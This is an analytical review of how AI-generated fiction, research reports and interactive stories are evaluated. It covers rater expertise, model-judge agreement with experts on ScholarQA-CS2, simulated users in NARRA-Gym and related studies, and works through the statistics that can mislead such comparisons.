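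| Stories from the 14 creativity tests | *New Yorker* authors | Writers, lecturers and agents | 2% |

No group rated another group's texts. The business students might also have preferred *The New Yorker* to GPT-3.5 if they had read both, and a specialist would find few themes to appreciate in an 80-word synopsis. A feature that hardly varies within a collection can't matter much to its readers, so the two profiles may partly reflect the texts each group read. The models differed as well. The 23% for the comic stories is an average across 12 models of very different quality, although the best of them, GPT-4, scored higher than the human writers on most criteria.

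The excerpt study is better evidence that readers themselves differ, because both groups judged the same pairs. Its results can also show how the choice of raters decides the winner. Suppose a researcher hires 100 raters who behave like those in the first test, where 27% of the trained writers' choices and 57% of the general readers' choices favoured AI. With 10 trained writers and 90 general readers, the overall share for AI is:

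0.10 × 27% + 0.90 × 57% = 54%

With 40 trained writers and 60 general readers, it is:

0.40 × 27% + 0.60 × 57% = 45%

From the same excerpts, the first researcher would report that readers prefer AI and the second that they prefer human writing. The preference reverses at about 23 trained writers. Reporting the two groups separately avoids this problem. The mix of raters can reverse a result only when the groups prefer different texts. After fine-tuning, neither group favoured the human writers, so no mix of these raters would have favoured them either.

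### Whose taste should count

The case for trained writers is that they see faults other readers miss and can explain them. An editor can act on the comment that a narrator over-explains her discomfort, but can't do much with "it didn't flow". General readers may also tolerate a fault in a short excerpt, such as three clichés in 450 words, but tire of it over 300 pages. And people with similar training often decide which fiction gets published.

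However, trained writers may agree partly because their courses taught them to admire the same things. In the interviews, one writer compared the "homogenizing voice of AI" to the effect of American MFA programmes. The same 28 people also wrote all of the human excerpts, so the raters probably shared many conventions with the writers they preferred.

General readers are the audience for most fiction. If a novel is meant to entertain them and they enjoy it, a specialist can't prove them wrong by pointing out its clichés. General readers' low agreement with one another may only reflect different tastes, but it makes their average preference a poor guide to what any one reader will like.

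The two positions conflict less when researchers specify what they want to learn. Trained writers can say whether a draft has a particular weakness, why one version is better made than another, or whether a story might satisfy a literary magazine. General readers can say which of two passages most people like them would choose. To learn whether an imitation captures an author's voice, a researcher would do best to ask people who know that author's books well. People with writing degrees and participants recruited through Prolific don't necessarily have that knowledge.

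Neither group's choices show which books people would buy. Chakrabarty and colleagues describe their general readers as broadly representative of book buyers, but selected them for education, language and a good record on Prolific, not for reading fiction. The excerpts also had no labels, whereas a buyer usually sees an author's name on the cover. In the study of short film synopses, the business students gave texts lower ratings when they knew that AI had written them. Chakrabarty and colleagues acknowledge that they would need a separate experiment to measure how disclosure affects their own results.

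Researchers could at least find out more about the general readers they hire. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* describes a short questionnaire on raters' reading and writing habits, which lets the researchers check whether judgements vary with those habits. General readers range from people who read a novel a week to people who haven't read one since school, and a publisher would probably want to know which of them preferred the AI's writing.

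## ScholarQA-CS2: researchers rank AI research reports

In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026), two experts with research degrees who compared the same pair of AI-written reports gave the same verdict only 55.0% of the time. The study found little sign that researchers agree more readily about reports than readers do about fiction, even though researchers can check much of a report against its sources. The team collected these verdicts for a meta-evaluation of ScholarQA-CS2, a set of test questions with a model judge that scores the answers. The researchers who ran the study work at the Allen Institute for AI, which also built the test and two of the systems compared.

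### How the model judge scores a report

A research-report system answers questions such as "How is diversity typically evaluated in recommendation systems?" by searching for papers, reading them and writing a long answer with citations. Many systems also support each claim with a quotation from the cited paper. ScholarQA-CS2 has 100 test questions about computer science that people had asked a public research tool.

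Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues (2025), in *AstaBench*, describe the scoring in detail. The judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, gives each report four scores:

- Answer recall is the share of necessary points that the report covers. Each point earns 0, 1 or 2, and critical points count twice as much as merely valuable ones.
- Answer relevance is the share of paragraphs that address the question.
- Citation recall is the share of claims that their citations fully support. A claim earns half credit if the system gives no quotation but the title of the cited paper suggests support.
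- Citation precision is the share of citations that support their claim at least partly, again with half credit if there is no quotation. The judge averages within each claim before averaging over claims.

Suppose a report on diversity in recommendation systems has ten paragraphs and ten claims:

| Score | What the judge finds | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Answer recall | One critical point covered and one half covered; one valuable point covered and one missing | (4 + 2 + 2 + 0) / 12 = 67% |
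| Answer relevance | One paragraph off the topic | 9 / 10 = 90% |
| Citation recall | Seven claims fully supported, two supported by a title only, one supported in part | (7 + 1 + 0) / 10 = 80% |
| Citation precision | Two of the seven supported claims also have a useless second citation | (5 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 10 = 80% |

The final score is the plain average, about 79%. The partly supported claim earns nothing for citation recall but full credit for citation precision.

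The judge doesn't check that a cited paper exists or that a quotation is genuine. Bragg and colleagues therefore discarded quotations from systems that had no access to real papers. A language model compiles the list of necessary points from the reports of ten systems under test, so the list omits any point that all ten missed and puts systems outside the pool at a disadvantage. When the researchers left out one system's reports and rebuilt the lists, answer recall fell by an average of 2.5 points for three of five systems and hardly changed for the other two. With lists built from only four systems, the average drop was 5 points.

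Experts still liked these lists. Hwang and colleagues asked them to compare the pooled lists with lists written by people and lists a model wrote from memory. The pooled lists won 70% of their comparisons, and the human-written ones won 28%. But the experts were told to look for coverage and comprehensiveness, which a list drawn from ten reports would naturally have.

Answer recall also tends to reward length. *ResearchQA* (Yifei, Chang and colleagues, 2025) measured a similar kind of coverage with and without an instruction to write about 250 words. Without the instruction, answers from Perplexity's research system averaged 1,431 words instead of 267, and coverage rose from 76.2% to 85.3%. ScholarQA-CS2's relevance score penalises paragraphs that stray from the question, but it doesn't penalise a report merely for being longer than the reader wants.

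### Gold, silver and bronze

Hwang and colleagues hired five experts through Upwork. Four had doctorates and one had a master's degree. Four specialised in computer science and one in mathematics. They earned $31 an hour on average.

For each question, an expert read reports from three of six systems. The six were the institute's own Scholar QA, a small model trained on Scholar QA's answers, Elicit, OpenAI Deep Research, Perplexity and STORM. The expert then awarded gold, silver and bronze medals for overall quality, based on personal preference, and could declare ties. A ranking took 45 to 50 minutes.

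Each ranking gives three pairwise verdicts: gold over silver, gold over bronze, and silver over bronze. Two experts ranked the reports for each of 200 questions (100 for testing and 100 for development), which gave 600 pairs with two verdicts each. At the stated time and pay, the work comes to over 300 hours and almost $10,000.

The model's scores almost never tie exactly. The researchers counted two scores as tied if they were closer than a threshold, which they set so that the model tied about as often as the experts. They then compared the model's verdicts and rankings with the experts':

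| Comparison | All pairs | Pairs where both experts agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict from model and expert | 51.6% | 62.4% |
| Correlation for single reports | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| Correlation for whole systems | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Correlation for whole systems, without Elicit | 0.70 | 1.00 |

The correlations are Kendall's tau-b, a version of tau that adjusts for ties.

The paper doesn't report how much agreement to expect by chance. With three possible verdicts, chance agreement would be 33% if all were equally common, and 36% if a fifth were ties and the rest split evenly. On either assumption, kappa is about 0.3 for two experts, only slightly better than chance, and about 0.25 for the model and an expert.

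In some of their disagreements, one expert declared a tie and the other picked a winner. The researchers counted these as full disagreements. They report that giving half credit in such cases would raise agreement from 55.0% to 82.9%, but this can't be right, because half credit would raise it only to 77.5% even if all the disagreements were of this kind. Full credit would fit the 82.9% figure, and would mean that the experts picked opposite winners in about 17% of pairs.

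Hwang and colleagues infer from agreement rates of 51.6% and 55.0% that the model agrees with experts about as well as experts agree with each other. That is true across all pairs, but the model still gave a different verdict on 38% of the pairs where the two experts agreed, which were presumably easier to judge. Because only two experts judged each pair, we can't tell whether a third would have done better or worse than the model on those pairs.

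### Why averages can be right when verdicts are not

The model's correlation with the experts was higher for whole systems than for single reports, and averaging explains at least part of the difference. Suppose system X really is better than system Y, but the judge recognises this on only 60% of questions, with its mistakes falling at random. Anyone who relies on one verdict will be wrong 40% of the time. The majority of many verdicts is much safer:

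| Questions judged | Chance that the majority favours X |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 9 | 73% |
| 25 | 85% |
| 101 | 98% |

A company choosing between X and Y could therefore trust the judge's total over 101 questions, but the judge's verdict on a single report is no more reliable than before, so a user can't depend on it to know whether the report they are reading is good.

Averaging over more questions removes only random errors. If the model judge consistently overrates a system, adding questions makes the wrong ranking look more certain. This may have happened with Elicit, which the model judge ranked second and the experts ranked fifth. Bragg and colleagues published scores of 85.5 for Elicit and 79.4 for OpenAI Deep Research, a gap far larger than the margins of error, but the experts ranked OpenAI's system higher.

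Hwang and colleagues suggest that they may have made Elicit's reports worse when they converted all of them to one format. Another possible cause is the citation scores, which Bragg and colleagues say drove the high totals of Elicit and Scholar QA. In a separate exercise, 15 researchers in AI and language processing checked 80 claims against the quoted evidence. They agreed with the model about whether the evidence fully supported the claim in 69% of cases. In 85% of the disagreements, the model had accepted a claim that the researcher rejected. Citation recall on these claims would therefore be about 22 points higher if calculated from the model's judgments than from the researchers'. This leniency wouldn't change the ranking if it applied equally to every system, but it may have helped Elicit in particular, because the researchers often found Elicit's claims confusing and agreement rose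 to 75% without them.

Six systems are also very few for a correlation. They form 15 pairs, 11 of which are in the same order in both published rankings. That gives a tau of 0.47, slightly above the reported 0.40. A random order would match at least as well 14% of the time. Without Elicit, nine of ten pairs match, which a random order achieves only 4% of the time. But the researchers removed Elicit after seeing that it caused the disagreement, so the higher figure describes the other five systems but is a weak test of the judge. The result could come from a good judge with one blind spot or from a mediocre judge.

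Changing the judge model made little difference. The researchers repeated the scoring with several versions of Gemini, Claude and GPT from 2025, and agreement with the experts stayed between 51.5% and 57.1%. The models' overall scores correlated with one another at 0.73 to 0.92, so the models agreed much more with each other than with people. A team that checked one of these models against another would therefore overestimate how well it matches expert judgment.

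### Asking people about the same quality

An overall medal doesn't show which of the four scores is at fault. On the 600 pairs, the model's relevance score alone matched the experts' preferences 34.5% of the time, about chance level. That could mean the model is bad at spotting irrelevant paragraphs, or that experts don't mind them much.

To separate these possibilities, Hwang and colleagues had experts judge each quality themselves before ranking the reports. The experts marked irrelevant passages, rated from 1 to 5 how fully the report covered what they expected, and checked the citations for five to eight central claims. Evaluating one set of three reports now took 90 minutes.

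The researchers also varied how well the experts knew the subject. In the first version, which they call near-expert, the four computer scientists each chose five test questions within or close to their specialty. In the deep-expert version, all five experts wrote five questions each, ideally about their own past or current research. The table gives the share of pairs where the model's score and the expert's judgement favoured the same report, or both tied:

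| Model's score | Near: overall preference | Near: same quality | Deep: overall preference | Deep: same quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 65.0% | 66.7% | 57.3% | 58.7% |
| Answer relevance | 31.7% | 43.3% | 22.7% | 54.7% |
| Answer recall | 25.0% | 58.3% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Citation precision | 53.3% | 50.0% | 49.3% | 50.7% |
| Citation recall | 43.3% | 63.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |

Agreement changed most for answer recall. The model's score matched experts' overall preference in only 25% of pairs, but it matched their ratings of coverage in about 60%. The model was measuring something that experts recognised as coverage, but coverage didn't decide which report they preferred. A developer who saw only the 25% might have discarded a usable score. Asking experts directly about citation precision did not improve agreement, perhaps because they and the model had checked different claims.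 When the 15 researchers judged the same claims and citations as the model, they agreed with it on 75% of citations.

The experts also differed in what they rewarded. One tended to give medals to reports they had rated highly for relevance and coverage, while another tended to favor reports with high citation recall and relevance. This fits Xu and colleagues' argument that specialists weigh the same qualities differently.

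### Does deeper knowledge help?

Hwang and colleagues conclude that the model resembles a near-expert more than a deep expert, but the evidence is thin. The near-expert version has 60 pairs and the deep-expert version 75, so the difference in overall preference (65.0% against 57.3%) is less than one standard error. For relevance, the percentage rises with deeper knowledge while the correlation falls slightly, from 0.26 to 0.23. The true uncertainty is larger than the standard error suggests, because each ranking yields three pairs and the same few people supplied all the rankings.

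Besides the difference in expertise, the deep-expert version had different questions, an additional rater, and FutureHouse's Falcon system in place of Elicit. Replacing Elicit should, if anything, have raised agreement, because Elicit had caused much of the disagreement.

There is also no steady trend. On questions assigned at random, which were often outside the expert's specialty, the model matched experts' preferences 51.6% of the time, less than in either of the later versions. Each question had only one rater, as on Storium, so we also can't tell whether deep experts would agree with one another more than the original pairs of experts did.

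### Reviewing disagreements with the model

The researchers then revisited passages where an expert and the model had disagreed about relevance. They chose ten questions with especially large disagreements from each version, highlighted 151 passages, and showed the expert the model's reasoning when available. The expert could keep the original answer, switch to the model's, or call the difference subjective.

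Experts insisted on their own answer only 15% to 17% of the time in both versions. Near-experts were more likely to switch to the model's answer, and deep experts were more likely to call the difference subjective. A significance test gave p = 0.004, but it treated the 151 passages as independent even though they came from at most five people.

Some of the switches probably corrected mistakes. An expert who has spent 90 minutes on three long reports will overlook things, as the teachers who rated WritingPrompts stories sometimes did. Someone working slightly outside their field may also not see why a technical detail matters until they read an explanation.

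But the experts also saw an argument for the model's verdict and none for their own. Convincing arguments misled the hurried raters in the study by Wen and colleagues, and could have influenced these experts too, even though they had more time and training. Both explanations predict that experts will defer more outside their specialty, because people who know less make more mistakes that need correcting and are also easier to persuade.

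The comparison is also complicated because the deep experts wrote the questions themselves. They may have resisted the model's arguments because they knew what they had meant to ask, not because they knew more about the field. For example, if someone asks how to measure diversity and wants only methods that work without user surveys, a paragraph on surveys is irrelevant to them, however good the model's argument for it.

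Researchers could test for undue influence as they could with model-drafted scores, by inserting wrong verdicts. They would use passages where expert and model had originally agreed, and support each wrong verdict with an argument as fluent as the model's real ones. If near-experts switched to the wrong verdicts nearly as often as they switched in the original study, most of the original switching would be due to undue influence. Until someone runs this test, the revised answers shouldn't replace the original ones in a meta-evaluation.

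### Higher figures from other tests

Hwang and colleagues list the agreement figures that other teams report for long research answers, and most are higher than their own. *DeepResearch Bench* (2025) and ResearchQA cover research tasks from many fields. OpenScholar (2024) is an earlier project on scientific questions.

| Test | Agreement between experts | Agreement between model judge and experts | Systems compared |
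|---|---|---|---|
| ScholarQA-CS2 | 55.0% | 51.6% | 6 |
| OpenScholar | 68% | 50% | 3 |
| DeepResearch Bench | 68.4% | 71.3% | 4 |
| ResearchQA | 84% | 75% | 3 |

It would be a mistake to conclude that the ResearchQA experts were far better raters. Yifei and colleagues tested their judge on pairs for which the experts' votes produced a clear winner. With two possible outcomes, chance agreement is about 50% instead of a third. They also gave the judge half credit or more for some ties, where Hwang and colleagues gave none. (The current version of their paper puts the judge at 74%, and describes a comparison of answers from two systems, not three.)

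In *DeepResearch Bench*, three experts scored each report, and the report with the higher average counted as preferred. An average of three scores is steadier than one person's opinion and rarely produces a tie, so it is easier to match. The model was compared with this average, while the experts were compared with each other. This helps explain how the model could agree with the experts more (71.3%) than they agreed among themselves (68.4%), and why the higher figure doesn't show that the model is the better rater.

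The choice of systems may matter even more. Hwang and colleagues recalculated their figures for two systems at a time. For Scholar QA and Perplexity, the best and worst in the experts' ranking, experts agreed with each other on 73.1% of pairs and with the model on 83.7%. For the two best systems, the figures were 55.3% and 43.4%. A team could therefore nearly double the model's reported agreement with experts by adding a bad system to the comparison. These percentages are rough because there are only about 40 pairs of each kind, but the same model and the same five people produced both results.

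Lv and colleagues did the reverse. They discarded weak reports and kept only the two best for each query, because an obvious choice teaches a model little about what people value. At least three experts compared each pair, and the researchers used the majority verdict. Low agreement on such close pairs would not mean that the experts had judged poorly.

A test with planted errors avoids some of these problems. In *Time to REFLECT* (2026), a language model inserts one specific fault into a report, such as an unsupported claim, and changes nothing else. Two people with graduate training in language processing confirm the fault. A model acting as judge succeeds if it scores the original higher than the altered version. The best of 14 models succeeded on 47.5% of the reports, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the judge in ScholarQA-CS2, succeeded on 24.5%.

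Equal scores counted as failures, so Gemini's 24.5% may partly reflect ties rather than higher scores for the faulty report. ScholarQA-CS2 also asks for claims one at a time, which might make a fault easier to find. Still, a judge that often misses a known fault can't be relied on to approve a single report. Planted errors can't entirely replace preferences, because a report without errors may still be useless to the person who asked for it.

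### Guidelines for testing a judge

Hwang and colleagues recommend using overall preferences only to check how a judge ranks whole systems. To check a particular score, they recommend asking people about the same quality, with instructions that match the judge's. The results for answer recall support this well. The recommendation about overall preferences is based on only six systems and a correlation that could plausibly be due to chance, so a team that follows it should compare more systems, including several of similar quality.

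Giving experts and the model matching instructions tests whether the model applies a definition as people would, but not whether the definition is good. If the score is the share of relevant paragraphs, experts and the model could agree perfectly on a score of 100% for a report whose ten paragraphs are all relevant but in a confusing order.

The researchers also want teams to publish their disagreements and describe the raters' expertise and the systems compared. This takes little work, and the figures for Scholar QA and Perplexity show how misleading a percentage can be without these details.

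Their advice on choosing raters is more doubtful. They propose deep experts for scores that require detailed knowledge, and near-experts for judges meant to imitate ordinary users, because they argue that specialists' knowledge adds variation that ordinary users wouldn't show. But near-experts are not ordinary users either, and the study included no ordinary users. Picking near-experts because they agree with the model more would also risk circularity. It is safer to decide who will read the reports, recruit those people, and accept whatever agreement results. Ratings from five experts in and around computer science can't establish how physicians or historians would judge reports in their own fields.

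## NARRA-Gym: rating stories that change with each player

Experts who compare research reports at least read the same reports. In interactive story generation, each person receives a different text, helps to write it, and judges the experience of playing as well as the words. If a story offers three choices at each of ten turns, the number of possible paths is:

3¹⁰ = 59,049

If players chose at random, it would take about 287 of them to give an even chance that at least two had taken the same path. Real choices are more predictable. If 60% of players pick the first option at each turn, 30% the second and 10% the third, two players make the same choice at any one turn 46% of the time (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²), but only about one pair in 2,400 makes the same choice at all ten turns.

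Players who make identical choices may read different stories, because the model writes new text each time. *ROBOPSY PL[AI]* (2025), which describes historical role-play run by chatbots, notes that the actions offered never repeat, so playing again doesn't teach players which actions were possible.

In *WhatELSE*, Lu, Zhou and Wang (2025) call the range of stories a system can produce its narrative space. One player's rating covers a single story from that space. In *Evaluating Quality of Gaming Narratives Co-created with AI*, Valdivia and Burelli (2025) asked ten specialists in game narrative and story generation to predict how 23 qualities would affect players' satisfaction. The panel expected players to be indifferent to only one of them, variety among a model's stories. That makes sense if most people play once, but a developer still needs to know whether the next player's story will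 be as good.

### From an opening description to a story

Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *NARRA-GYM for Evaluating Interactive Narrative Agents*, built a test environment in which every model runs the same kind of session, called an episode. The user first describes their situation or mood, answers a short questionnaire and picks some keywords. The model turns these into a premise, a setting, characters, an outline and an opening scene. In one example, a user who feels stuck in a routine gets a story about a burned-out worker who finds a hand-drawn map to a forgotten coastal village and walks into a bookshop whose owner speaks in riddles.

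At each turn, the user picks one of the choices on the screen or types anything they like. The program then goes through these steps:

1. It collects the recent dialogue, the user's profile and notes on the plot so far.
2. The model writes the next part of the story.
3. The program checks whether the plot has advanced.
4. If needed, the model plans ahead or makes an object for the story, such as a letter that the user can unfold.

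With every model, the program requires a concrete change in the plot from the eighth exchange onwards and steers the story towards an ending from the fourteenth. It also logs every prompt, response and intervention, so researchers can trace a bad episode to a weak premise or a forgotten clue.

However, the program hides some of a model's faults. It replaces a badly formatted turn with safe text, and if a story stalls, it can add a revelation or a new goal. Two models could therefore get the same score even though one needed far more help. Researchers can check this in the logs, and they should report the number of interventions next to each score.

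### Eight simulated users

In the main comparison, nine models current in early 2026 each ran one episode with each of eight simulated users. The users include Mei, a doctoral student who feels paralysed by her dissertation, and Sara, who has a four-month-old baby, has hardly slept and is tired of people telling her to enjoy this time.

Three model judges scored all 72 episodes from 1 to 5. They rated seven story qualities, six of which also appear in HANNA, and four aspects of user experience, including satisfaction and whether the user would want to use the system again. The episodes had no actual users, so the judges had to guess the user experience scores from the transcripts.

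Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest average for story quality (3.90), followed by Claude Opus 4.6 (3.48). The next three models were within 0.06 points of each other, and Qwen3.5 came last with 2.43. Sonnet was one of the judges, but Gemini 3.1 Pro also gave it the highest average, so a preference for its own writing can't fully explain the result.

Huang and colleagues attribute the judges' disagreements mainly to differences in strictness, which averaging should cancel out. For user experience, Gemini gave Sonnet's eight episodes an average of 5.00, the maximum, while GPT-5.4-mini gave them 2.25. A constant difference in strictness wouldn't change how the models rank, but a judge that gives every episode full marks can't help identify the bad ones. On two of the eight episodes, the judges were four points apart, the full width of the scale.

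In one of those two, Mei's, the story turned her shame into a task to manage before she was ready. Huang and colleagues found that even weak episodes were usually grammatical and consistent. The more common problem was that the story didn't address what the user was resisting, which a rater can't see without knowing what the user wanted.

Opus's scores for story quality ranged from 1.38 to 4.52 across the eight users. The researchers interpret such ranges as a sign that a model fails with particular users. But each model had only one episode with each user, and a second would have gone differently. Several episodes per user would show whether the model fails with that kind of person or whether one episode happened to go badly.

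### Whether simulated users behave like people

Episodes are comparable because every model is tested with the same eight simulated users. For the results to apply to real users, the simulated ones must behave as people do, and the judges must react as people would.

The largest comparison of this kind, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), had 451 people and 31 simulated users bring the same 165 customer service requests about flights and shopping to the same AI agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users. Simulated users tended to give all the necessary details at once and to stay calm when the agent made mistakes. When GPT-4o simulated the user, 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% were polite, compared with 15% of people's.

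Zhou and colleagues combined six measures of similarity to people into an index from 0 to 100. The best simulated user scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. The same simulated user scored only 45.1 for communication style, which could matter for stories. A real Mei might type three words or close the window, so a simulated Mei who answers in full sentences and plays to the end would make the storyteller's job easier.

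Telling the model to behave more like a person didn't solve the problem. In a small trial, instructions based on these findings made some habits more realistic, but the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Some personas may also be more realistic than others. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, describes a study in which simulated users imitated some demographic and dialect groups better than others. NARRA-Gym's personas include a retired teacher in Manchester and a composer in Seoul, so a model's score with one of them may partly depend on how well that person is simulated.

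Researchers can also make the simulated player difficult. *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (2026) describes a player who is suspicious, impatient or mischievous and tries to make the story contradict itself. This is a good way to find faults, but it can't show how often ordinary players would run into them.

In *Creating Hybrid Interactive Narrative Systems with LLM* (2026), a model plays the hunter in a version of Little Red Riding Hood, where the story cannot continue if the hunter kills the wolf too early. The paper presents these simulated runs as quick feedback before an expensive study with people, and acknowledges that they only approximate human behaviour. Zhou and colleagues similarly recommend comparing systems broadly in simulation, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks to check that the ranking holds.

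### Twelve people and 80 episodes

NARRA-Gym's human study provides a partial check of this kind. Twelve people described their own experiences and then played episodes by three to eight unnamed models in random order. An episode took about 20 minutes or more, so anyone who played eight spent over two and a half hours. They rated each episode as soon as it ended, because in longer sessions people had trouble remembering the early ones. They could also return to earlier episodes and change their scores, so they could compare episodes, as the crowd workers did who rated human and GPT-2 stories side by side.

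Scores from different people weren't directly comparable because everyone had a different story and a different idea of what deserves a 4. Huang and colleagues therefore converted each person's scores into a ranking and combined the rankings with the Plackett–Luce model. This gives each storyteller a strength and treats a ranking as a series of choices, first the best of all the episodes, then the best of those left. If models A, B and C have strengths of 4, 2 and 1, the probability that a rater ranks them in that order is:

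4 / (4 + 2 + 1) × 2 / (2 + 1) = 38%

The researchers then look for the strengths that make the actual rankings most likely. Strict and lenient raters count equally, and raters don't all need to play the same models. The published formula doesn't account for ties, even though a person who scores eight episodes on a five-point scale has to give some of them the same score.

People also ranked Sonnet and Opus in the top two places for both story quality and user experience. They ranked Qwen3.5 and Doubao higher for story quality than the model judges had, and Gemini did comparatively well for user experience. Huang and colleagues conclude that model judges are good enough for a first screening, but not for choosing between mid-ranked models.

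That advice is sensible, but the human ranking of those models is uncertain too. With 80 episodes and nine models, each pair of models shared a rater only six or seven times on average. If two models were equally good, one of them would still win at least five of six comparisons 22% of the time. The human study also used different opening descriptions from the simulated one, which could change the ranking.

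People's scores exceeded the model judges' most for user experience, especially for wanting to use the system again. The size of that gap depends partly on how the researchers converted the scores, because people had only three options for this question and the judges had five. In the customer service study, by contrast, GPT-5.1 overestimated people's willingness to use the agent again, so researchers can't correct model judges by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

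People also tended to give higher scores for surprise and complexity than the model judges did. Huang and colleagues suggest that a twist may mean more to a player whose own decisions led to it. This is plausible, but the scores may also differ because the judges were models. Ratings from people who only read the transcripts could separate the two explanations. They would also make it possible to measure inter-rater agreement, which the players' ratings don't allow because each episode had only one player.

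### Choosing lines during a game

Researchers can get several ratings of the same text in a branching story by fixing the text in advance. Akoury, Yang and Iyyer (2023), in *A Framework for Exploring Player Perceptions of LLM-Generated Dialogue*, did this with *Disco Elysium*, a detective game with 1.1 million words of dialogue. They recruited 28 fans who had finished the game to play through one of its conversations. Some of the detective's lines came in two unlabelled versions, one by the game's writers and one by GPT-4. Everyone took a different route, but 100 of GPT-4's 112 lines received at least three ratings.

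Players chose the original line over GPT-4's in 61% of 1,158 judgements. After each choice they saw the next line of the conversation and could change their minds. They gave 71 reasons for switching to the original and 14 for switching to GPT-4's version. In hindsight, 32% of GPT-4's lines were illogical.

The second judgement favoured the original, because the next line was always the one the game's writers had written to follow it. A line that changed the direction of the conversation could seem illogical even if a good reply to it was possible. The players had also spent an average of 83 hours on the game, so they may have recognised some of the original lines. And the result concerns a 2023 model that wrote its lines without knowing what each player had done.

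The reasons players gave would be hard to collect from anyone else. In one scene, the detective picks up a suspect's gun in the original but asks to examine it in GPT-4's version. One player thought it made no sense to ask, since the suspect had thrown the gun away. Another chose GPT-4's line, explaining, "I am being passive aggressive here." Both said their choice felt more appropriate, and each choice suited the detective as that player was playing him.

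However, stopping to justify choices changes the experience. Players each read about 200 lines and had to stop and judge 41 of them, which probably made them read more critically than someone absorbed in the story.

If researchers wait until the end, they should still ask about more than the overall experience. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes a randomised experiment with 130 players. Those who typed freely and received generated replies felt more autonomous than those who picked from scripted options, but they also reported more mental effort and less trust, and found the game less usable. The two groups' ratings of the overall experience didn't differ significantly. Writers of interactive stories can't answer these questions for the players. *Elsewise* (2026) points out that writers can't fully know which actions a model will support, so they may think of a player's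 freedom differently than players do.

### Co-authors and professional writers

In *NarrativeLoom*, Ma, Peng and colleagues (2026) collected ratings from people who had written stories with GPT-4o, then showed some of the stories to outsiders. Fifty participants each wrote for 20 minutes with two systems, an ordinary chatbot and NarrativeLoom. NarrativeLoom used ten personas, such as a mystery writer and a comedian, to propose what should happen next. Participants picked a proposal and could edit it before the system expanded it into 800 to 1,000 words.

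Four professionals (two screenwriters, a creative producer and a journalist who also writes) compared 20 pairs of the finished stories, with two of them judging each pair. They chose the NarrativeLoom story in 38 of 40 judgements. On average, NarrativeLoom's stories passed 9.7 of the 14 creativity tests, and the chatbot's passed 5.0.

The co-authors saw much less difference. They rated NarrativeLoom higher than the chatbot for the diversity of its ideas (4.08 against 3.66 out of 5), the only significant difference among six qualities (p = 0.037). Six independent tests would produce at least one result below 0.05 by chance about 26% of the time. The chatbot had the higher average for coherence (4.20 against 3.88).

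One explanation is that the two groups judged different things. The professionals compared finished texts, and the NarrativeLoom stories were twice as long (about 3,800 words against 1,900), which left more room for dialogue and character development. The co-authors rated their experience of using each system and remembered the proposals they had turned down. Pride may also have affected their ratings. A writer whom Ma and colleagues interviewed before designing the system said of making the final decisions, "so this is my story." If people are proud of both their stories, they rate both more highly, and the gap between the ratings shrinks as they approach the top of the scale.

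Ma and colleagues also report that novices and experienced writers valued different things. Novices rated NarrativeLoom higher than the chatbot for novelty (4.26 against 3.78), while experienced writers rated them about equally. Experienced writers found the chatbot easier to use (4.67 against 4.39), and novices slightly preferred NarrativeLoom. But the differences between the two groups were not statistically significant, so the paper's claim that novices benefited more is only a hypothesis. The professionals scored the NarrativeLoom stories higher by similar amounts whichever group had written them.

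The selection of participants could have favoured NarrativeLoom. Of the 94 people who passed an initial test, the researchers included only 50 in their analysis. They excluded anyone who spent less than 20 minutes with the systems or completed fewer than two sections of a story in NarrativeLoom. The second rule, which had no equivalent for the chatbot, removed people who got little done with NarrativeLoom and ensured that every NarrativeLoom story had at least two long sections.

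### What revised prompts reveal

Outside the laboratory, people show some of their preferences by what they ask for next. Deshmukh and colleagues organised revised story prompts from WildChat into 24,291 trees. The earliest prompt is the root, and each later prompt branches from the earlier one it most resembles. If a user asks for a scene from a Canadian sitcom, changes it to a Korean family drama, then goes back to the sitcom and adds a character, the tree has two branches.

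About 40% of the changes concerned the plot. This is useful evidence of what people want to control, and collecting it didn't require interrupting them. But a revision doesn't show whether they liked the previous story. A user who replaces one character with another may have been disappointed, or may have enjoyed the story enough to want another version. The end of a tree is just as ambiguous, because people stop either when they have what they wanted or when they give up.

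Some repetition comes from the model's refusals. With sensitive prompts, users sent the same text again after 17% of refusals, compared with 8% of other responses. But trees with sexual or similarly explicit content were 1.54 times as large as the same users' other trees even when the model had refused nothing, so refusals don't explain everything. A large tree could be a sign of compulsion as much as quality.

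A few people also dominate the data. The typical user had one tree, but the most active had 5,560, or 23% of the total. The researchers used internet addresses and similar prompts to infer which trees belonged to the same user, so this could be more than one person. An average over all trees would disproportionately reflect that user's taste, so several of the analyses use only one tree per user. Companies that measure interest by conversation length would miss most of this behaviour, because 94% of revised prompts continued from a prompt in a different conversation.

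### When to ask and whom

| Evidence | What it can show | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings during play | How a player reacts to a particular moment | Interruptions, and not knowing where the choice will lead |
| Ratings afterwards | What the whole experience was like | Memory, novelty, pride, and the absence of people who quit |
| Outside readers of the transcript | Whether the text works for someone who didn't help write it | Not knowing what the player wanted, and differences in length |
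| Edits, revised prompts and continued play | What people do when nobody asks them | Refusals, habit, ambiguous motives and a few very active users |

Novelty affects ratings during play too, and it can make people keep playing for a while. Researchers can't separate its effect from that of quality in a single session. Ma and colleagues' participants spent 20 minutes with NarrativeLoom, which was unfamiliar, and 20 with a chatbot, a kind of tool many of them had probably used before. If NarrativeLoom's lead in diversity came from its unfamiliarity, that lead would shrink over several weeks of use.

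Researchers could measure pride by asking players to rate their own story and one that somebody else played with the same model. If players consistently prefer their own and outside readers don't share that preference, taking part has probably raised the scores. The higher scores may still be valid for people who will only ever play their own stories, since they may care more about that enjoyment than about a stranger's opinion. But anyone who wants to publish the result needs to know what outside readers think.

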